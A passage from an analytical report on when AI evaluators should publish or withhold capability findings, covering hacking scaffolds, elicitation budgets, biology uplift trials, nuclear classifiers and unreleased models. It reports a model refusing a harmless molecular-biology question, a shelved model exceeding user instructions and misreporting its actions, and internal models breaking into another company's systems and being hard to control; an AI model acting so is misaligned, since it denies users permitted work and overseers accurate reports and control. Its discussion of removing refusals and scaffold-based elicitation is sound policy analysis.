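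Attackers can also train on tests. Wallace and colleagues trained their worst-case biology model partly on published tests, including WMDP, which other researchers had built to measure hazardous knowledge. The tests probably contributed little, since much of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But Wei and colleagues improved their small hacking model by training it on just 33 of its own successful attempts. They could do this because they had practice puzzles and an automatic way to tell which attempts had worked, both of which a published test set with a working grader provides.

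Private tests become less useful as models improve, even if nobody leaks them. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time at the longest tasks in its set of short hacking tests. Those tasks can no longer measure the limits of these models' abilities, so there is less reason to hide them from developers.

### How the advantage decays

Outsiders may reinvent a scaffold, somebody may publish one that is just as good, or the next model may not need it.

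Others can quickly rediscover simple ideas for scaffolds. Between April and July 2026, Fort, Vidoc Security and Zhang each described a scaffold that processes code one piece at a time, though they may have read one another's work. The phpIPAM test suggests that this idea can make a large difference, but it would be a poor candidate for secrecy.

Companies also publish more elaborate designs. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has described the stages of its system for finding flaws, and said that a single run of a simpler predecessor found only about half of the bugs that several runs would find, mostly the easier ones. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a scaffold that costs about $30 per investigation with Claude Sonnet and about $150 with Claude Opus. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, cost about as much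 as Sonnet, though it needed nearly three times as many tokens to reach the same conclusion. A scaffold that works with many models improves all of them, including those without effective safeguards, so publishing one can do more harm than publishing a finding about a single model.

New models do some of the work that scaffolds used to do. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes asking an OpenAI model to look for flaws in zlib, a widely used compression library. The model judged that reading such well-studied code would waste tokens, so it built its own tools to test the running program. Earlier models with the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious. Trail of Bits was working with OpenAI at the time, so it had some incentive to present the model favorably.

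PentesterLab (2026), in its newsletter of 4 August, described the same trend at Winfunc, which used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in the web server NGINX. Winfunc is removing detailed instructions from its scaffold because newer models no longer need them. In PentesterLab's view, the threat model, the choice of where to look and the standard of evidence still matter. A test set can reveal all three, so it may stay sensitive longer than the scaffold used to run it.

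Some methods stay useful longer than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests where they tried it. But larger budgets usually helped newer models more, so knowing that long runs help may become more useful over time. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a new release doesn't replace every older method.

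A holder can turn the size of a gain into a rough expiry date. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, which it measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, gives

Months of model progress = 4.7 × log₂(gain in task length)

A scaffold that doubles the length of tasks a model can finish provides a gain equal to about five months of progress, and one that increases it by half provides less than three months. AISI's larger budget raised the length from two hours to fourteen for the best models, a gain of about thirteen months. After the corresponding number of months, outsiders without the method can expect a newer model to perform as well.

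The estimate is too long if progress speeds up. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when models had 50 million tokens per task. The estimate is too short if the method also helps the newer model, because people who have the method then stay ahead.

### Judging a particular method

The holder should first consider the hours and skill that went into the method, including the failed attempts. A finished scaffold often looks obvious, but knowing what didn't work would save a reader much of the effort. PentesterLab's July newsletter describes two researchers, Joseph Thacker and JD, who spent five months building a system that reportedly found 126 flaws. Most of what their first version reported failed basic checks. At one point, 80% of their tokens went on trying to log in to websites, until they set aside a computer just to stay logged in. Reading their account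 could save someone much of those five months. Even so, 35 of the 126 flaws, or 28%, had already been reported, so a method that is hard to build doesn't guarantee unusual results.

Novelty is harder for a method's holder to judge. A search of published work will catch some equivalents, and a colleague who hasn't seen the method can say how they would approach the problem. The holder can also ask the model to design a scaffold for the task. Wei and colleagues' small model improved its own scaffold, though with very uneven results, and SRLabs found that the preparation Gemma needed could be automated. If a model proposes much the same method when asked, outsiders can get the method as easily as the headline finding.

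To measure the gain, the holder should run the same model on the same tasks with the same budget, several times with the method and several times without, and count both successes and false alarms. The comparison should be with the best public scaffold. Suppose students copy fourteen of forty biscuits using plain Wren, twenty-seven using Wren with a free recipe program, and thirty-one using Wren with the testers' program. The testers' program then gains a copycat four biscuits, because the copycat could have downloaded the free program.

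The case for secrecy is strongest when a method took skilled people months to build, nobody outside has anything similar, and it is much better than the best public alternative. A method that took an afternoon to build is rarely worth hiding, however large its effect, because others can easily build it too. Between these extremes, the holder can describe the general approach but keep the prompts, code and trained models private, as Wallace and colleagues did.

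### When evaluators get less out of a model than outsiders will

Evaluators usually work to a deadline with a fixed budget. Outsiders who download a model can keep trying for years, with scaffolds built after the tests. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore gives only a lower bound on the capabilities others may elicit from it.

A test with too small a token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

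Evaluators can often tell in advance that a token limit is too low. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A model limited to 2.5 million tokens will therefore almost certainly fail a 20-hour task. If the success rate levels off well before the limit, evaluators have better grounds for concluding that the model can't do the task, at least with that scaffold.

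Testers can also miss a capability by making too few attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. If the true rate is one in two hundred, ten attempts will all fail 95% of the time, while an outsider who makes a thousand attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 an attempt, that would cost $10,000.

In a calculation of this kind, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded group might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that the number would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

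Some developers have promised to take outsiders' resources into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to scale up its elicitation to match the resources of the attackers it worries about. The company received 75% for this, with a recommendation to give more detail about the resources it assumes attackers have.

When evaluators report that a model cannot do something, readers need to know the budget, the number of attempts, the kinds of tools and whether the safeguards were on. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacked the capability or the test was too weak to reveal it. Evaluators can publish these details while withholding prompts and code. Publishing them carries some risk if the success rate was still rising when the test reached its budget limit, because an attacker then learns that a bigger budget may work. In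 that case, the evaluators should run a larger test before they publish anything reassuring.

A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous is most reliable when the evaluators' methods are better than any outsiders have, but those methods are also the most worth keeping secret. Methods worse than public ones need little protection, but a finding based on them gives little reassurance.

If one group keeps its best scaffold secret, it also weakens other groups' evaluations, since they will elicit less capability from the models they test and may conclude that a capability is absent when it isn't. Researchers disagree about whether to publish such enhancements, but a group can help others without publishing. It can run its private scaffold on their models and return only the scores, as SecureBio does when it runs its private tests for developers.

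## Weighing findings that need expertise or a laboratory to confirm

A good scaffold gets more answers out of a model, but someone still has to check which are right. In hacking this is easy, because the attacker can run the code. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a model can find a flaw and attack it entirely inside digital systems, while harm in biology requires someone to obtain materials and get a procedure to work in a laboratory. A written answer is poor evidence that the procedure would work. An evaluator who has shown the answer to a specialist, or watched people try it in a laboratory, has evidence that the model's other users lack. That confirmation is usually the hardest part of a biology finding to rediscover, and access to the model doesn't provide it.

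### How much work confirmation saves

Suppose Wren offers three plausible versions of each stage of a biscuit recipe (dough, baking and coating), and only one version of each stage works. That makes 27 possible recipes. A copycat who can judge only the finished biscuit will have to bake 14 recipes on average to find the right one. A pastry chef who can tell after each stage whether it went well needs about two attempts per stage, or six in all. Someone who has read the tasting panel's verdict on which recipe works needs to bake only that one.

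The saving also depends on how reliable the model is. If each suggestion works with probability p, independently of the others, a copycat needs 1/p attempts on average, which is ten when the model is right 10% of the time, two at 50%, and 1.1 at 90%. Confirming a particular answer therefore saves a lot of work when the model is usually wrong and almost none when it is usually right. But the copycat doesn't know how reliable Wren is, and questioning it won't show whether its advice works in the laboratory. The main claim of a hacking finding is easy to rediscover because anyone can have the model try the attack.

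Evaluators look for evidence of dangerous capabilities with question sets, expert grading, and trials in which novices work on paper or in a laboratory. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking about these tests, as about any scientific experiment, what the researchers measured and which claims their measurements support.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI. They found that the companies relied heavily on question sets. They judged one of these, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), substantially more informative about real risk than the other two in common use. The VCT, from 2025, has questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. These draw on tacit knowledge, which specialists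 pick up through practice and rarely write down. To get a question right, a person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so blind guessing on a list of five has a 1 in 32 chance of success.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

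The experts' score probably understates what they can do at work. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). And o3 got more than half the questions wrong. A virologist would catch some of those mistakes, but a novice would have trouble spotting them because o3 gives right and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

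SecureBio has kept the questions private. It wrote them so that nobody could find the answers on the internet, and publishing them would defeat that purpose and let developers train on them. SecureBio probably also considered the potential for harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one developer's results on the test, describes the test as excluding explicitly hazardous material but covering methods that could have harmful uses. The answer key is more sensitive than the questions because it contains confirmed laboratory advice that a novice could not assemble by querying a model.

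The VCT now has 279 questions, and 172 of them require images. Developers who test a model on text alone use the other 107, on which experts scored 21.1%.

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a question set is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous" because question sets leave out so much of real laboratory work. For example, one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, tests whether a model can spot errors that the test's makers introduced into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many such tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones that experts think matter most for real risk.

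A published VCT score gives an attacker little help because it shows that a model often answers correctly, but not which of its answers to trust.

### Asking an expert to mark the answers

Expert grading fills part of that gap. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher had several models write a report on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples, and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the subject well, graded the reports. They cost $4.59 in total to produce and took 3 to 27 minutes each. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 85%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, partly because it missed inconsistencies in one of its sources. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question on biosecurity grounds.

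Anyone could cheaply generate reports like these; DeepSeek's cost five cents. But a reader without Quick's knowledge would not have noticed the inconsistencies that Opus 5 missed, and would have had no reason to prefer one report to another. The published marks give readers that reason. Publishing them did no harm here, but readers could use similar marks on answers about a dangerous procedure to choose which answer to follow.

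An expert's grade doesn't prove that a procedure works, and it doesn't establish uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that having experts judge a model's output doesn't show what a user could do with it, or what the same user could have done with a search engine. Measuring uplift requires a trial with ordinary people.

### Novices working on paper

Early trials using written tasks found little uplift. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference in how workable people's attack plans were with and without a model.

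Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models from 2025. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a selection of problems from eight sets, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

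The most useful result for estimating rediscovery is that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues think the participants used the models badly. Some may also have rejected correct answers because they could not recognise them. The safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses.

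Only ten people, none with a background in science or engineering, answered the trial's written questions. The problems also had known answers, so the participants never had to deal with an experiment that failed for no obvious reason.

### Novices working in a laboratory

Hands-on trials are rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that untrained people usually lack skill rather than knowledge, and that hands-on trials can take months to plan and run.

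*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the rest to have only the internet.

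The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

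Hong and colleagues designed the trial carefully, registering their main measure in advance and ensuring that the people marking the results did not know who had used a model. But far fewer participants finished than expected. The planners had assumed that 18.8% of participants using the internet and 40.4% of those using models would finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

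Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers with a non-significant result to check which effects they can rule out, instead of reporting that there was no difference. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. By that standard the trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, because the confidence interval for its core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without models, though a doubling is still possible. The trial also gave participants equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find, and limited them to eight weeks, which a determined attacker could exceed.

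Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have been unable to recognise wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It draws on the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. One step, choosing which of the supplied materials to combine, needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that many had requested several materials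 and then used the wrong ones, or used the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and people could not tell it was wrong until the experiment failed.

| Evidence | Example | Effort | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | VCT | About $0.4 million to build; easy to repeat on new models | The model often knows the answer |
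| Expert grading | *Asking open models about molecular biology* | $4.59 in model use, plus a specialist's time | Particular answers are right |
| Novices on paper | Zhang and colleagues | 57 people, up to 13 hours per problem | Novices can get right answers from the model |
| Novices in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 153 people, eight weeks, $1.9 million | Novices can carry out the steps |

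The costs of the question set and the laboratory trial come from METR (2026), an article by a researcher who helped run the trial. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Finding people who could organise it was a bigger obstacle than money.

### How later models change the picture

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result, now more than a year out of date, as a worst case. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, people have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current models can accurately guide a user through the kind of procedure that the trial modelled. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests,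 are still rising even though newer models refuse more requests.

Other evidence suggests that there is still a gap between the advice AI models give and the results people get in the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The agents interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, which is the help someone needs after an experiment fails. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria, which rewarded agreement with the laboratory's decision. That decision isn't always the best one, so some low marks may be undeserved.

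A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would probably find more uplift, especially in steps that depend on correct written advice. How many more novices would finish is much less certain, because better advice would help only a little if manual skill was the main obstacle.

### Withholding a confirmed positive result

The trial's planners expected 40.4% of people to finish with models and 18.8% without. If that had happened, a full report would have shown would-be attackers that beginners can follow the models' advice, which model gave the best advice, and which tasks it helped with most. Nobody could have learned any of this by querying the models, although all of them were commercially available.

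In the formula for the value of secrecy, P₀ is then low despite public access to the model. An attacker would need a laboratory and months of work to get the same assurance, and might mistake a failure caused by clumsiness for a sign that the advice was bad. The case for withholding is strongest when the result names the model and the task, because those details make a general worry specific enough to act on. If the model is open-weight, the confirmation remains useful to attackers as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, so it may never be safe to publish.

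A vague positive statement adds much less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said publicly that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model gave significant help with such weapons, and it tightened its protections. The statement explained why the safeguards had changed but did not identify which of the model's answers were reliable.

### Publishing null results

The trial's result gives an attacker almost no help. It indicates that a beginner using mid-2025 models would probably fail, which is more likely to discourage an attacker than to help one. Details such as where participants got stuck could be useful, but whoever holds the findings can remove those details and still publish the result. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing, and the board authorised publication.

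The public, however, would have lost a good deal if Hong and colleagues had kept the result to themselves. According to METR, it surprised most specialists and experienced forecasters, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also established how often novices succeed without any model, a rate that people had disagreed about and that any later trial needs for comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range after the forecasters saw the result and one another's estimates. Without publication, other researchers would have needed another $1.9 million and another year to learn the same thing.

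Publishing a null result can lead people to relax too much. A paper can guard against this by stating the models' dates and the largest effect that the trial could not rule out, which here is about 2.6 times.

Withholding a result can also reveal it. If an institute publishes every null result and withholds every positive one, readers can guess the outcome of any announced trial whose results never appear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a restricted-access register of trials, so that independent reviewers can see the plans but the public can't. Where a trial is already public, the holder can release a general result, whether positive or null, and withhold only the model, the task and the method.

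Ho and Berg found that companies withhold far more than caution requires. In 2025, Anthropic described a trial in which participants without a model scored 25%, and set the level for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. This threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range. Publishing it would not have helped an attacker. Companies also often omitted who the testers were and how hard they tried to elicit the capability, which would not have helped an attacker either. Ho and Berg add that companies have a reason to underreport dangerous capabilities, because a bad result brings extra restrictions. Withholding a null result or a vague reassurance on safety grounds therefore deserves more suspicion than withholding a confirmed positive result.

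### Attackers who can check the answers themselves

This assumes that the attacker can't confirm the answers without help. A trained virologist with bad intentions can confirm them, at least on paper, much as Quick marked the open models' reports. For that person P₀ is already close to P₁, and withholding an expert's marks achieves little. Chan and colleagues think people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped, but they could test this only for growing cells, and almost all their participants were beginners. Trials with expert teams would settle more, but METR expects them to be much harder to run.

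An attacker also doesn't need a controlled trial. The $1.9 million paid for measuring how much a model helps, which requires comparing success rates across dozens of people. An attacker needs only one success and can get it for less, although they would still need a laboratory. Nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without any model.

Models are also getting better at checking findings. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may reduce the expertise people need by helping them troubleshoot and interpret technical output. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test OpenAI published for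 its GPT-6.2 models, in which a model carried out parts of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. Robots may also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

A novice could also put the same question to several models and trust the answer they agree on. This probably catches careless mistakes, but it is weaker than asking several specialists, because models trained on much the same literature are likely to share its gaps. As models become more reliable, though, novices waste fewer attempts, and keeping a particular confirmation secret becomes less useful. Anyone who withholds one should test again whether secrecy still helps whenever a much better model comes out.

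### Nuclear weapons

Findings about nuclear weapons are the hardest to confirm, because governments classify the facts needed to check an answer. An outsider can ask a model how a bomb works but can't look up whether the reply is correct, and can't test it without material that is very hard to get. Similarly, the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a design but depended on Livermore to tell them whether it would work.

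Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that nuclear risks from AI models are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear information is sensitive. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency's experts tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. Firstpost noted at the time that Anthropic had disclosed no findings.

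Withholding results makes more sense here than almost anywhere else. If the agency publicly marked a model's answer as correct, it would be publishing the classified fact. Marking an answer as wrong would also reveal something, because it would rule out one possibility. A single score over hundreds of questions would reveal much less, but it would still help an adversary decide how far to trust the model.

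Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use the results without publishing them. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list so that it could share it outside the classified system. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. Anthropic could not show the agency its users' conversations, so it wrote artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly.

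The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that only about a quarter of the examples were harmless, so the false-positive rate of zero is based on perhaps 80 conversations. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, but a further check cleared them.

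Someone using a downloaded model faces no such filter but still can't tell whether its answers are true, so in this case the government's silence about which answers are correct provides more protection than any safeguard on the model.

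## Handling findings about models outsiders cannot use

Outsiders can't question a model that its developer has never released, whereas they can question a public model about nuclear weapons even if they can't check its answers. A finding about an unreleased model can therefore stay secret as long as the weights stay secure and no other developer offers an equally capable model. This is the clearest exception to the argument that secrecy about capability findings achieves little.

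Many findings fall under the exception for a while, because developers usually use a model internally before they sell it. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

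The exception covers findings about the model, but not all discoveries made with it. Suppose Wren's developer keeps it in house. Outsiders can't learn by experiment that Wren works out recipes from labels, but they can still buy the biscuits, and a good pastry chef or another company's model might work out the same recipes. Similarly, many of Mythos Preview's discoveries were flaws in software whose code anyone could read, so others might find them too.

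### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its main findings about Mythos Preview in detail, though it could have withheld them because it did not plan to release the model generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In a test on Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete attack.

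That last result would be sensitive if it were about a public model. It did little harm while novices had no way to use Mythos Preview, but it would also be a fair guide to any equally capable model that went on sale later.

Carlini and colleagues also described their method. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies of the model then worked on different files. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The method works with other models, so restricting access to Mythos Preview did not limit who could use it. But hiding the method would have protected little, because it was simple and Anthropic had used it in earlier exercises.

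Anthropic held back most of the outputs. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and an attacker could have used their details without any access to the model. For one flaw, in software that runs virtual machines, Carlini and colleagues described the type of mistake and what an attacker could do with it but did not name the program. They gave full details only of flaws that the maintainers had already fixed.

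Few of the flaws had been fixed, partly because Anthropic was reporting them slowly. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, it paid security professionals to check the most serious flaws before reporting them. The professionals gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model rated severity sensibly, although Anthropic hired the professionals and chose which reports to send them.

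Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the missing details made some of their claims hard to verify. To compensate, they published cryptographic hashes of several unpublished reports. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the report once the disclosure process ended, at most 135 days after it told the affected party. For a flaw it reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

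Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can hash it and confirm that the company had already written it in April. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic had some document, which might describe a serious flaw or a trivial one. A few hashes also cannot support the broader claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

### Who received access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA, before the launch.

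By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries. These members had to meet security requirements first. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who could apply for the tier that suited their work. By then the programme covered a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

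Each expansion made a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The true rates are unknown, but the number of members matters a great deal even when each is careful. But more members can also fix more software, which shortens the time the flaws need to stay secret.

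### Shelved and internal models in late 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI shelved a model in September because of how the model behaved. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

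Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests showed that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

There is little safety reason to hide a finding like this. An attacker who can't use the model would gain nothing from knowing that it disobeys. Other developers could use the details to look for the same behaviour in their own models, so publishing them would probably do more good than harm. The developer has commercial reasons for silence, but these are separate from safety.

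A model can be dangerous even if outsiders cannot use it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing internally had broken into another company's systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success, while it strengthened its safeguards.

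By late November, the gap between internal and public models had become news. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

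Mills relied on unnamed sources, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff, so the report is weak evidence of how common the fears are. It is better evidence that stronger models exist, because the companies had already used some in public. An Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, produced with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Neither company denied having stronger models in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

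The report also shows how findings about internal models leak. Outsiders learned that a model was hard to control without querying it, because employees told a journalist. Even if a developer cuts off outsiders' access to a model, it may be unable to keep a headline finding secret when hundreds of its staff know it.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy protects unpatched flaws best, since it has to last only until users install the fix.

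Silence also avoids warning attackers. Some criminals and intelligence services keep a stock of secret flaws. If they learn that defenders have a powerful new tool for finding flaws, they have a reason to use their stock quickly, because it may soon be worthless. Anthropic accepted this risk when it announced Mythos Preview before most of the fixes were ready, though it could not have kept a programme with about 50 organisations quiet for long.

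Competitors can also learn what is possible from a finding about an unreleased model. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, so a rival could conclude that it would get the same ability by continuing as before. This information probably made little difference at first, because OpenAI must have trained most of GPT-5.5, which has similar ability, before the announcement. It would matter more if a developer had succeeded with a method that rivals had given up on.

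### What secrecy costs

When outsiders can't use a model, they can't check its developer's claims about it. Sceptics of Mythos Preview had to test public models on flaws that Anthropic had already described, which could not show how good Mythos Preview was. A developer may exaggerate an ability to attract customers or investors, or understate one to avoid restrictions, and outsiders will have trouble detecting either.

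The same problem affects claims about safety. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, told reporters that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and may run without the usual safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In his view, the evaluations that companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

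Silence about findings also gives defenders less warning of what public models will soon do. Anthropic's announcement gave them sixteen days before GPT-5.5 went on sale, where silence would have given them none. If Anthropic had announced its own model's abilities on 24 February, when staff first had the model, defenders would have had 58 days. Anthropic could hardly have done that, because it learned much of what the model could do over the following weeks, but the comparison suggests how much warning defenders can lose with each week of silence. The extra time could have helped a hospital that needs a month to update its computers.

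Defenders can act on a warning that contains no dangerous details. A warning that "models that write working attacks overnight will be on sale this year" is enough for a company to speed up its updates and turn off old systems. So the main finding about an unreleased model may be worth publishing even when all the model's outputs must stay secret, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

### Christiano's case for sharing, and the replies

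Christiano's 2023 argument for openness supports that choice. He also thought that better public understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk from powerful AI by tens of percent. The main objection was that sharing information would speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare. Christiano answered that the people pushing hardest for progress already know the models well, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also argued that many companies are already investing so much that extra enthusiasm adds little, and that faster progress now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later, which recovers some of the lost time.

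His rough numbers fit on one line:

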